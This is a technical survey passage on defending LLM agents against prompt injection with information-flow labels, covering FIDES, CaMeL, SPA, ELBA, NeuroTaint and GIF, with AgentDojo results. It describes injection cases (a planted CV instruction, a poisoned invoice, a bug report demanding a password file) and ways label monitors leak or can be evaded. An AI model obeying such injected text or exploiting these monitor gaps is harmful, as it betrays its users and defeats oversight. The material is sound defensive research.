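The monitor could check whether the arguments match the user's message. A match would show that the email supplied neither the address nor the text, but the email could still have affected the decision to send. For instance, an attacker might get the model to send the same invitation fifty times, and every call would contain only the user's own words. This is an implicit flow, and the context label catches it because it covers the decision as well as the arguments.

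If the assistant sends the invitation before it reads the emails, the context label is still T and the monitor allows the call. But many tasks require the assistant to read first. Once it has read the emails, the context label stays at U for the rest of the conversation, so the monitor would refuse even an unrelated invitation an hour later. The agent could ask the user to approve each refused call, although Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that attackers can exploit them.

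Confidentiality labels can block the invitation even when every sender is trusted. Suppose each label is the set of people who may read an email, as in one of the lattices that Costa and colleagues use. The join of two labels is their intersection, because only someone allowed to read both emails may read text based on both. Say Ben's email is for Ben and the user, and Carla's is for Carla and the user. After the assistant reads both, only the user may read what it writes, so it can't send Dana anything.

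Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of such restrictions on ELBA, using workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. All four models they tried resisted every ordinary attack, even without label checks. The team therefore simulated a worst case, in which any model call that received an injected instruction carried it out. Each model faced 735 attacked runs:

| Model | Attacks resisted without label checks | Attacks resisted with label checks | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks |
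|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The checks stopped every attack, but the agents completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks. ELBA can also run a model call in a separate scope, using a `toLabeled` block, so an agent with one context label and no such scopes would probably complete even fewer.

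### Running the model again without the untrusted text

If the outsider's email had no influence on the invitation, the monitor could in principle ignore the email's label. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at this, a system that looks for a less restrictive label under which the model would have written nearly the same output.

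Let x be the prompt, C the labelled documents in the context and y the model's output. For a label L′ below the context label, let C′ contain only the documents whose labels can flow to L′. The system accepts L′ if

> perplexity(y given x and C′) − perplexity(y given x and C) ≤ λ

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text, and λ is the largest increase the designer will tolerate. The system starts at the context label and works down the lattice. When a label fails the test, the system doesn't try the labels below it on that path.

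The invitation would go through these steps:

1. The model reads all three emails and requests the invitation. The context label is U.
2. The system removes the outsider's email and measures how well the model predicts the same request from the remaining text.
3. The request follows from the user's message, so the perplexity barely changes and the label T passes.
4. The system runs the model again without the outsider's email. It discards the old request and uses the new one, which has the label T.

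The fourth step guarantees that the outsider's email cannot affect what the model writes in the second run, because the email is not in the model's input. Even if the perplexity test is wrong or an attacker fools it, the new request will depend only on trusted text. A missed influence therefore doesn't reduce safety, but the second version may be worse if the output needed the email.

The guarantee covers the text of the new output but not the choice of its label, which depends on a test that involved the removed document. Suppose one secret document leads to a public answer and another leads to a secret one. An observer who can see whether a public answer appears learns something about the document, much as `leakBool` revealed a secret through a label. (This leak is an inference from the algorithm. With only two labels, it reveals at most one bit per answer.)

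Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. One test used 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles, one trusted and one untrusted. The trusted article alone was enough to answer 647 of them. The smaller model found the better label for 57% of these 647, but 23% of the labels it lowered should have been left unchanged.

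Another test used 40 conversations with an agent, and in 20 of them the answer depended on an untrusted document. In one of the other 20, a user asked for the population of New York City, and the agent found the answer in both a trusted and an untrusted source. The method lowered the label in 17 of these other 20 conversations with the smaller model and in 19 with the larger one. Asking the models which documents had mattered worked in only 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one. When the answer depended on the untrusted document, leaving it out reduced the overlap with a reference answer by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

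The method needs only a few extra model calls when there are two labels, but the number can grow exponentially with the number of documents if their labels are all incomparable. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the label from falling, which blocks useful work without causing an unsafe action.

### Auditing influence after the run

Rerunning the model removes the need to know exactly what influenced the original output. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) try to detect that influence in *Ghost in the Agent*. Their tool, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log after a run and reports which untrusted sources affected which sensitive tool calls.

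NeuroTaint records where outside text enters the context and follows it through later steps. If the agent saves the text in long-term memory, NeuroTaint saves its source too, so it can trace the text when the agent retrieves it days later. For each sensitive call, it then looks for signs of the source in the arguments:

- **Exact copies:** it adds a unique marker to the source text and checks whether the marker reappears.
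- **Partial copies:** it looks for sequences of characters that the source and the arguments share.
- **Paraphrases:** it converts both texts to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how similar they are.
- **Short passages in long documents:** it splits the source into pieces and compares each piece separately.

These tests miss influence that leaves no text behind. In one example from Cai and colleagues, a fake policy email causes an agent to forward customers' messages to an attacker, but no text from the policy appears in those messages. When the four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint therefore prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source. For the invitation to Dana, the answer should be yes, and NeuroTaint would raise no alarm.

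Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half are designed so that untrusted text influences a sensitive call, and the rest have no such influence, although some include misleading similarities, such as a source and an output on the same topic. The team ran each scenario five times and took the majority verdict. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory.

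These results estimate accuracy on scenarios that the tool's own developers wrote. The correct answers come from each scenario's design, which a model may not follow. When Cai and colleagues replaced the small model GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, recall fell to 0.547. They suggest that the stronger model blocked some attacks before the sensitive call, so there was no influence to find.

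When an audit misses an influence, an attack that has already happened goes unreported. A miss would be worse if a monitor used NeuroTaint's verdicts to lower labels during a run, which Cai and colleagues do not propose. Each miss would then give an untrusted call the label T and let it through. Even 13 misses in 200 cases would matter, because an attacker can try many wordings and keep the ones that work. Siddiqui and colleagues' search made mistakes more often on the news articles, but those mistakes were safe because the model never saw the removed text in the second run.

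### Graded labels

With ordinary labels, one sentence from an outsider has the same effect on the context label as a hundred pages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels, which would record how much information each output contains about each input. The paper also suggests removing or changing inputs to see how the agent's actions change, and tracing influence through the model's internal computations. It presents all three as open problems and does not test them.

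Štorek and colleagues have developed a version of the graded approach. Before a model processes a token, it converts the token to an embedding. Their method, GIF, considers what would happen if someone added a little random noise to the embeddings of one passage. If the noise would noticeably change the model's probabilities for the next token, the passage gets a high score:

> score = ½ log det(Id + τM)

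Here τ is the variance of the noise, Id is the identity matrix, and M is a matrix that records how strongly each small change to the passage shifts the probabilities. Štorek and colleagues prove, with a computer-checked proof, that

> information about the noise in the next token ≤ score + o(τ) as τ → 0

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes.

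In one example, a company's agent screens job applicants and obeys an instruction hidden in one applicant's CV to recommend that applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the context. A policy could flag the recommendation because most of the measured influence came from untrusted text.

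The proof's guarantee covers only tiny changes to the text already in the context, but an attacker can replace the whole text. The formula can also give a low score to a decisive passage. M contains a factor that approaches zero as the model becomes certain of its next token, so an instruction that makes the model certain might barely raise the score. This follows from the formula, but how often it happens in practice would have to be measured. The software also estimates the score from random samples, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm.

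The score is therefore only an estimate for a monitor's decision. A monitor that treated low-scoring text as harmless could miss an influence and let an attack through. It is safer to use the score to select text for further checking. Štorek and colleagues pass the highest-scoring passages to a second model, which decides whether to block the action. On AgentDojo, this model read 27% to 37% as many tokens as one that checked the agent's full record.

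With any of these methods, the designer must also decide which pieces of text get their own labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this labelling granularity and points out that token boundaries alone don't determine it. A designer could label each message separately or, for an agent that browses the web, label text by the site it came from. In the email task, a single label on the whole tool result would force Siddiqui et al.'s method to remove all three emails, while a label on each email would let it keep the two from colleagues.

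But finer labels on the inputs do not lower the context label. If the model reads the outsider's email, the join still includes U. An agent can benefit from separate labels only if it keeps some of the labelled text away from the model that chooses its actions, as FIDES, CaMeL and *SPA* (2026) do.

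## Separate labels for the data an agent handles

One way to stop an outsider's email from raising the context label is to keep the email away from the model that chooses the tool calls. Simon Willison, a programmer, proposed this design in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A planner model chooses the tool calls without reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that can't call tools. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to this pattern and hides from the planner only the data that would raise the context label.

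### Hiding a tool result in a variable

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part, such as the body of one email, with the context label. If the part's label can flow to the context label, FIDES adds the part to the context. Otherwise, it stores the part and its label in a variable outside the context and shows the planner only the variable's name. The context label stays the same in both cases.

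The planner can then use the variable in three ways:

```
tool(..., #x, ...)     puts the contents of #x into a tool call,
                       where they keep their own label

query_llm(q, #x)       asks the quarantined model question q about #x
                       stores the answer in a new variable, labelled with
                       the join of the context label and the label of #x

inspect(#x)            puts the contents of #x into the context
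                       raises the context label to include the label of #x
```

With `query_llm`, the planner also specifies the type of the answer, such as yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. The software that runs the quarantined model can enforce the type by blocking any token that would violate it.

A tool call now has one label for the decision to make it and another for each argument, so a policy can set different requirements for each. For a messaging tool, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring the call and the recipient to be labeled T (trusted) but allowing the message to be labeled U (untrusted).

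### The invitation goes through

In the earlier email task, the user supplied Dana's address and the text of an invitation, but the monitor blocked the invitation because the assistant had read an outsider's email. FIDES handles the same task like this:

| Step | Label of the new data | Where the data goes | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| the user makes the request | T | context | T |
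| the tool returns the colleagues' two emails | T | context | T |
| the tool returns the outsider's email | U | variable `#email3` | T |
| the planner requests `send_invitation` | T | tool call | T |

The check is now T ⊑ T, so the invitation goes out. The text of the outsider's email can't have influenced the planner's decision, because the planner has seen only the name `#email3`.

The user might also want Dana to receive a summary of the outsider's email. The planner asks the quarantined model for one and passes the answer on unread:

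```
query_llm("Summarize this email", #email3)      answer stored in #summary
send_message(to = Dana, message = #summary)
```

The call and the recipient have the label T and the message has the label U, which the messaging policy allows. The outsider can still spoil the summary, for instance by telling the quarantined model to write nothing, but can't redirect the summary or trigger another tool call.

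### An address from the outsider's email

Suppose the user instead asks the assistant to invite whoever the outsider recommends. The address must now come from `#email3`, so the restriction applies again. If the quarantined model extracts the address, the answer has the label U, but the policy requires a trusted recipient. If the planner opens the email with `inspect`, the context label rises to U, and so does the label of the call. A policy that ignored the recipient's label would allow the extracted address and let the outsider decide who gets the invitation.

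The outsider has less influence if the answer can take only a few values. Costa and colleagues therefore add the answer's type to its label, ranking yes-or-no answers below choices from a list, and those below free text. A policy can then let the planner read an untrusted yes or no and still act. For example, the planner can ask whether an email requests a meeting and create a calendar event only if the answer is yes.

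For the invitation, the quarantined model could choose from the user's contacts. With 16 contacts, the outsider controls at most four bits, enough to pick the wrong colleague but not to add a stranger. A new address would have to be free text, which the policy blocks. The limit also applies only to each answer separately. The join of two yes-or-no types is still a yes-or-no type, so the label would not show that a planner had asked hundreds of questions and pieced together a long text. (This is an inference from the way the types combine.)

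Otherwise, someone has to endorse the address. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* extends FIDES with a planner called PRUDENTIA, which has access to the labels and policies and can ask the user to endorse a variable before opening it. If a harmless but untrusted email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known author could also justify a more trusted label.

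Endorsement removes the protection from whatever data it covers. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands test an agent that may endorse data when the user's request calls for it. Of 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks, the attacker succeeded in two. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the label checks block this attack, but they also block the payment when the file is genuine.

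### What FIDES gained over a single label

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an agent that has only a context label, using the 97 tasks in AgentDojo. Both ran on GPT-4o and on o1, an early reasoning model. With label checks on and no attacks, they completed these percentages of the tasks:

| Environment | Context label only, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Context label only, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
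| office work | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| travel | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| banking | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| average | 41.9 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks with GPT-4o and 16 more with o1. It did worse on travel tasks, where many tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks. Hiding data helped little there, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

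The security test used GPT-4o and paired each task with attacks from the same environment. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that AgentDojo misjudged or that the policies allowed by design. A single context label was therefore enough to stop these attacks, though separate labels improved task completion.

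The policies in this test were more lenient than the messaging policy above. For consequential actions, they checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments, so an untrusted address could pass. A stricter policy would probably have reduced FIDES's lead. The test also left out answer-type enforcement, which most AgentDojo tasks don't need.

### The version in Microsoft's Agent Framework

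In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that each item of content can have an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label. The confidentiality levels are public, private and user identity, which covers the most sensitive personal data. If a tool returns several items, each keeps its own labels.

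The check before a tool call is coarser. According to Microsoft's documentation, it uses the current context label. By default, the framework moves untrusted results into variables so they don't affect this label, but a developer can turn this off.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker's report tells it to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. With hiding off, this instruction reaches the main model, which may follow it. The agent can read the file, but the private contents make the context private, so the comment tool will not run. With hiding on, the instruction never reaches the main model.

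In these examples, each policy covers a whole tool, which either accepts untrusted input or doesn't. Such a policy can't require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. The defaults are also risky, because the framework treats an unlabeled tool's output as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a web search tool, an attacker's page enters the context labeled T. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

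Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes related prototypes for GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent. It suggests that requests for approval should show where untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to private data.

### Labelling the values of a generated program

Like LIO, FIDES has one label for the context and separate labels for the data it wraps. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to a fine-grained monitor. Its planner writes a whole Python program from the user's request before the agent reads any data. A special interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

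According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. These records serve as integrity and confidentiality labels. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the arguments and their records. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that the planner can't use all of Python, because CaMeL excludes user-defined and recursive functions.

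For the original invitation, the planner might write:

```
emails = read_emails(3)
send_invitation("dana@example.com", "Lunch on Friday?")
```

Both arguments in the second line come from the user, so the policy allows the call. The program has the same form as `t := not s` followed by `r := p`, which a fine-grained monitor also allows. If the program takes the address from the outsider's email instead, the address carries a record of its source, and a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the call.

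CaMeL's planner can include an `if` that depends on an email, but it can't read the email and then decide what to do the way a FIDES planner can with `inspect`.

Garby, Gordon and Sands found several leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the run takes, which allows the leak that the no-sensitive-upgrade check prevents. Untrusted text can also count as trusted when it is placed inside a longer string. Finally, CaMeL reruns failed programs from outside the interpreter without tracking what the failure revealed, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract a secret one bit at a time.

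Planning before reading stops many attacks without any label checks. Of the 144 combinations of user task and attack that Garby and colleagues count in AgentDojo's banking tests, 97 require a tool call that a program for the user's task would normally never contain. But this protection failed in two runs with CaMeL's checks off. The user had asked for the instructions in a file to be followed, so the planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool.

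The checks stopped every attack in the completed banking runs, but they also reduced CaMeL's usefulness. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without them and 18 with them. Zhou and colleagues found a similar drop on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, where they compared CaMeL with ELBA, their agent system built on LIO. The table shows how many tasks each completed without attacks:

| Model | CaMeL, no label checks | CaMeL, label checks | ELBA, no label checks | ELBA, label checks |
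|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With label checks, the coarse-grained system completed 37 of 84 runs and the fine-grained one completed 20. Without the checks, the coarse-grained system completed 64 and the fine-grained one 61. The systems also use different policies, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of granularity. ELBA took about three times as long overall because it calls the model again as new data arrives.

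*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that delegate work to other agents. In ordinary CaMeL, a program can paste a tool result into the instructions for another agent, whose planner then reads it. The extended interpreter forces such data into separate variables that the second planner can't read, and preserves the record of where each variable's data came from.

### A plan checked before it runs

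Girrens and Wang's *SPA* also has the planner write a complete plan before the agent reads anything, but it checks the labels before the plan runs. The plan language has only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. Because the language is so simple, every dependency is visible in the plan's text.

Suppose a step calls tool f with inputs x₁ to xₙ. With trusted data at the bottom of the order, as before, the step and its result get these labels:

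> λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)
>
> λ(result) = λ(step) ⊔ λ_out(f)

Here pc is the program-counter label, and λ_out(f) is the label of anything the tool adds, such as text from the web. SPA accepts the step only if λ(step) ⊑ λ_in(f), where λ_in(f) is the most restrictive input label the tool accepts. A quarantined call adds nothing, so its answer gets λ(step). At a branch, SPA joins the condition's label to pc and checks both sides. Variables from inside a branch can't be used outside it, so SPA avoids CaMeL's leak through an untaken branch.

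SPA would accept the original invitation and reject the version with the outsider's address, before the agent had read any email. It would also reject the summary for Dana if the messaging tool required trusted input. Although SPA labels the recipient and the message separately, it checks their join against one policy for the whole tool. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument to recover lost tasks.

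SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. In one example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. SPA stores the number, its label, and a description of what the number represents. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The planner, which can read only the description, adds a step to retrieve the number. The number returns with its original label U, so it can't reach a payment tool that requires trusted input.

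Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. They also split the 97 tasks into sequences of requests to test the stored results:

| | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| single requests, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| single requests, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| several requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| several requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

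Most of the protection again came from planning first, since few attacks succeeded even without label checks. In the last row, AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful although SPA had rejected the plans. When a request needed a result stored by an earlier one, its plan retrieved that result 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks were a weak test of stored data, because few were designed to take effect in a later request.

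### How the match with LIO breaks down

The three operations on a FIDES variable have close counterparts in LIO:

| FIDES | LIO | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| variable | labelled value | FIDES hides only data that would raise the context label |
| `inspect` | `unlabel` | the context label doesn't come back down afterwards |
| `query_llm` | `toLabeled` | the quarantined model can't call tools |

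Zhou and colleagues compare calling another agent inside a `toLabeled` block in ELBA with making a quarantined call. Both return a labelled value, but the agent in the block may also use tools, because LIO checks the label before each tool call. For example, it could read an untrusted page and then search the web, whereas a quarantined model could only return an answer.

`query_llm` also avoids the leak that `leakBool` exploited in LIO's older `toLabeled`. The planner specifies all of the quarantined model's inputs before the call, and nothing the model reads can change the label of its answer.

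Passing a variable to a tool resembles a write in the coarse-grained calculus λdCG, where the monitor also checks the label of the contents separately from the current label.

Variables can still reveal information while unopened. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the channel names and the messages, but the planner can count the variables. It chooses an empty channel and passes on its name without reading it. Anyone who can post messages can therefore influence the choice while the context label stays at T. λChair had a similar gap because its request handler could count the papers without opening them.

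### Whether the equivalence carries over

Vassena and colleagues proved that coarse-grained systems can match fine-grained ones by putting every expression in a program in its own `toLabeled` block. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Garby and colleagues prove a similar result for agents, so the following argument is an inference from their designs.

The program around the model poses no obvious obstacle. One could add an operation `ask`, which sends a value to a model and returns its reply, to both of Vassena and colleagues' calculi. In the fine-grained calculus, the reply would get the join of pc and every label in the value sent. The coarse-grained translation would be:

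```
cg(ask e)  =  toLabeled (do
                lv ← cg(e)
                v  ← open lv and everything inside it
                return (ask v))
```

Opening everything raises the current label to the same join, so `toLabeled` gives the reply that label. The theorem would have to compare the probabilities of replies instead of single replies, and the model would have to receive identical text in both versions.

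If an agent writes programs, the translator would also have to convert each program as the model produced it, which seems possible because every construct has its own fixed pattern. If the model retains earlier messages, the conversation behaves like a reference whose label can change. Garby, Gordon and Sands treat it as such a reference, with a no-sensitive-upgrade check, in a language that also labels every value.

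The translation can't go inside the model call, however, because the call has no inner expressions to wrap separately. Even if a monitor labelled every number in the model's arithmetic, the output would still get the join of all the labels, since each token depends on the whole context. The output would therefore have the same imprecise label under either kind of monitor.

To get a more precise label, a designer has to split the call into several calls that read different data, as FIDES does. Adding a `toLabeled` block leaves the result of an expression unchanged, but splitting a model call may change the answer because each call reads less text. Suppose the user wants to invite Dana to lunch unless the emails suggest a problem. A model that reads all three emails might notice that the restaurant has closed. A planner that can't read the outsider's email learns this only if it asks the quarantined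 model the right question.

In Costa and colleagues' tests without label checks or attacks, FIDES's task completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1. Much of the loss with GPT-4o occurred because it confused variables or failed to use the quarantined model consistently, mistakes that better models can avoid.
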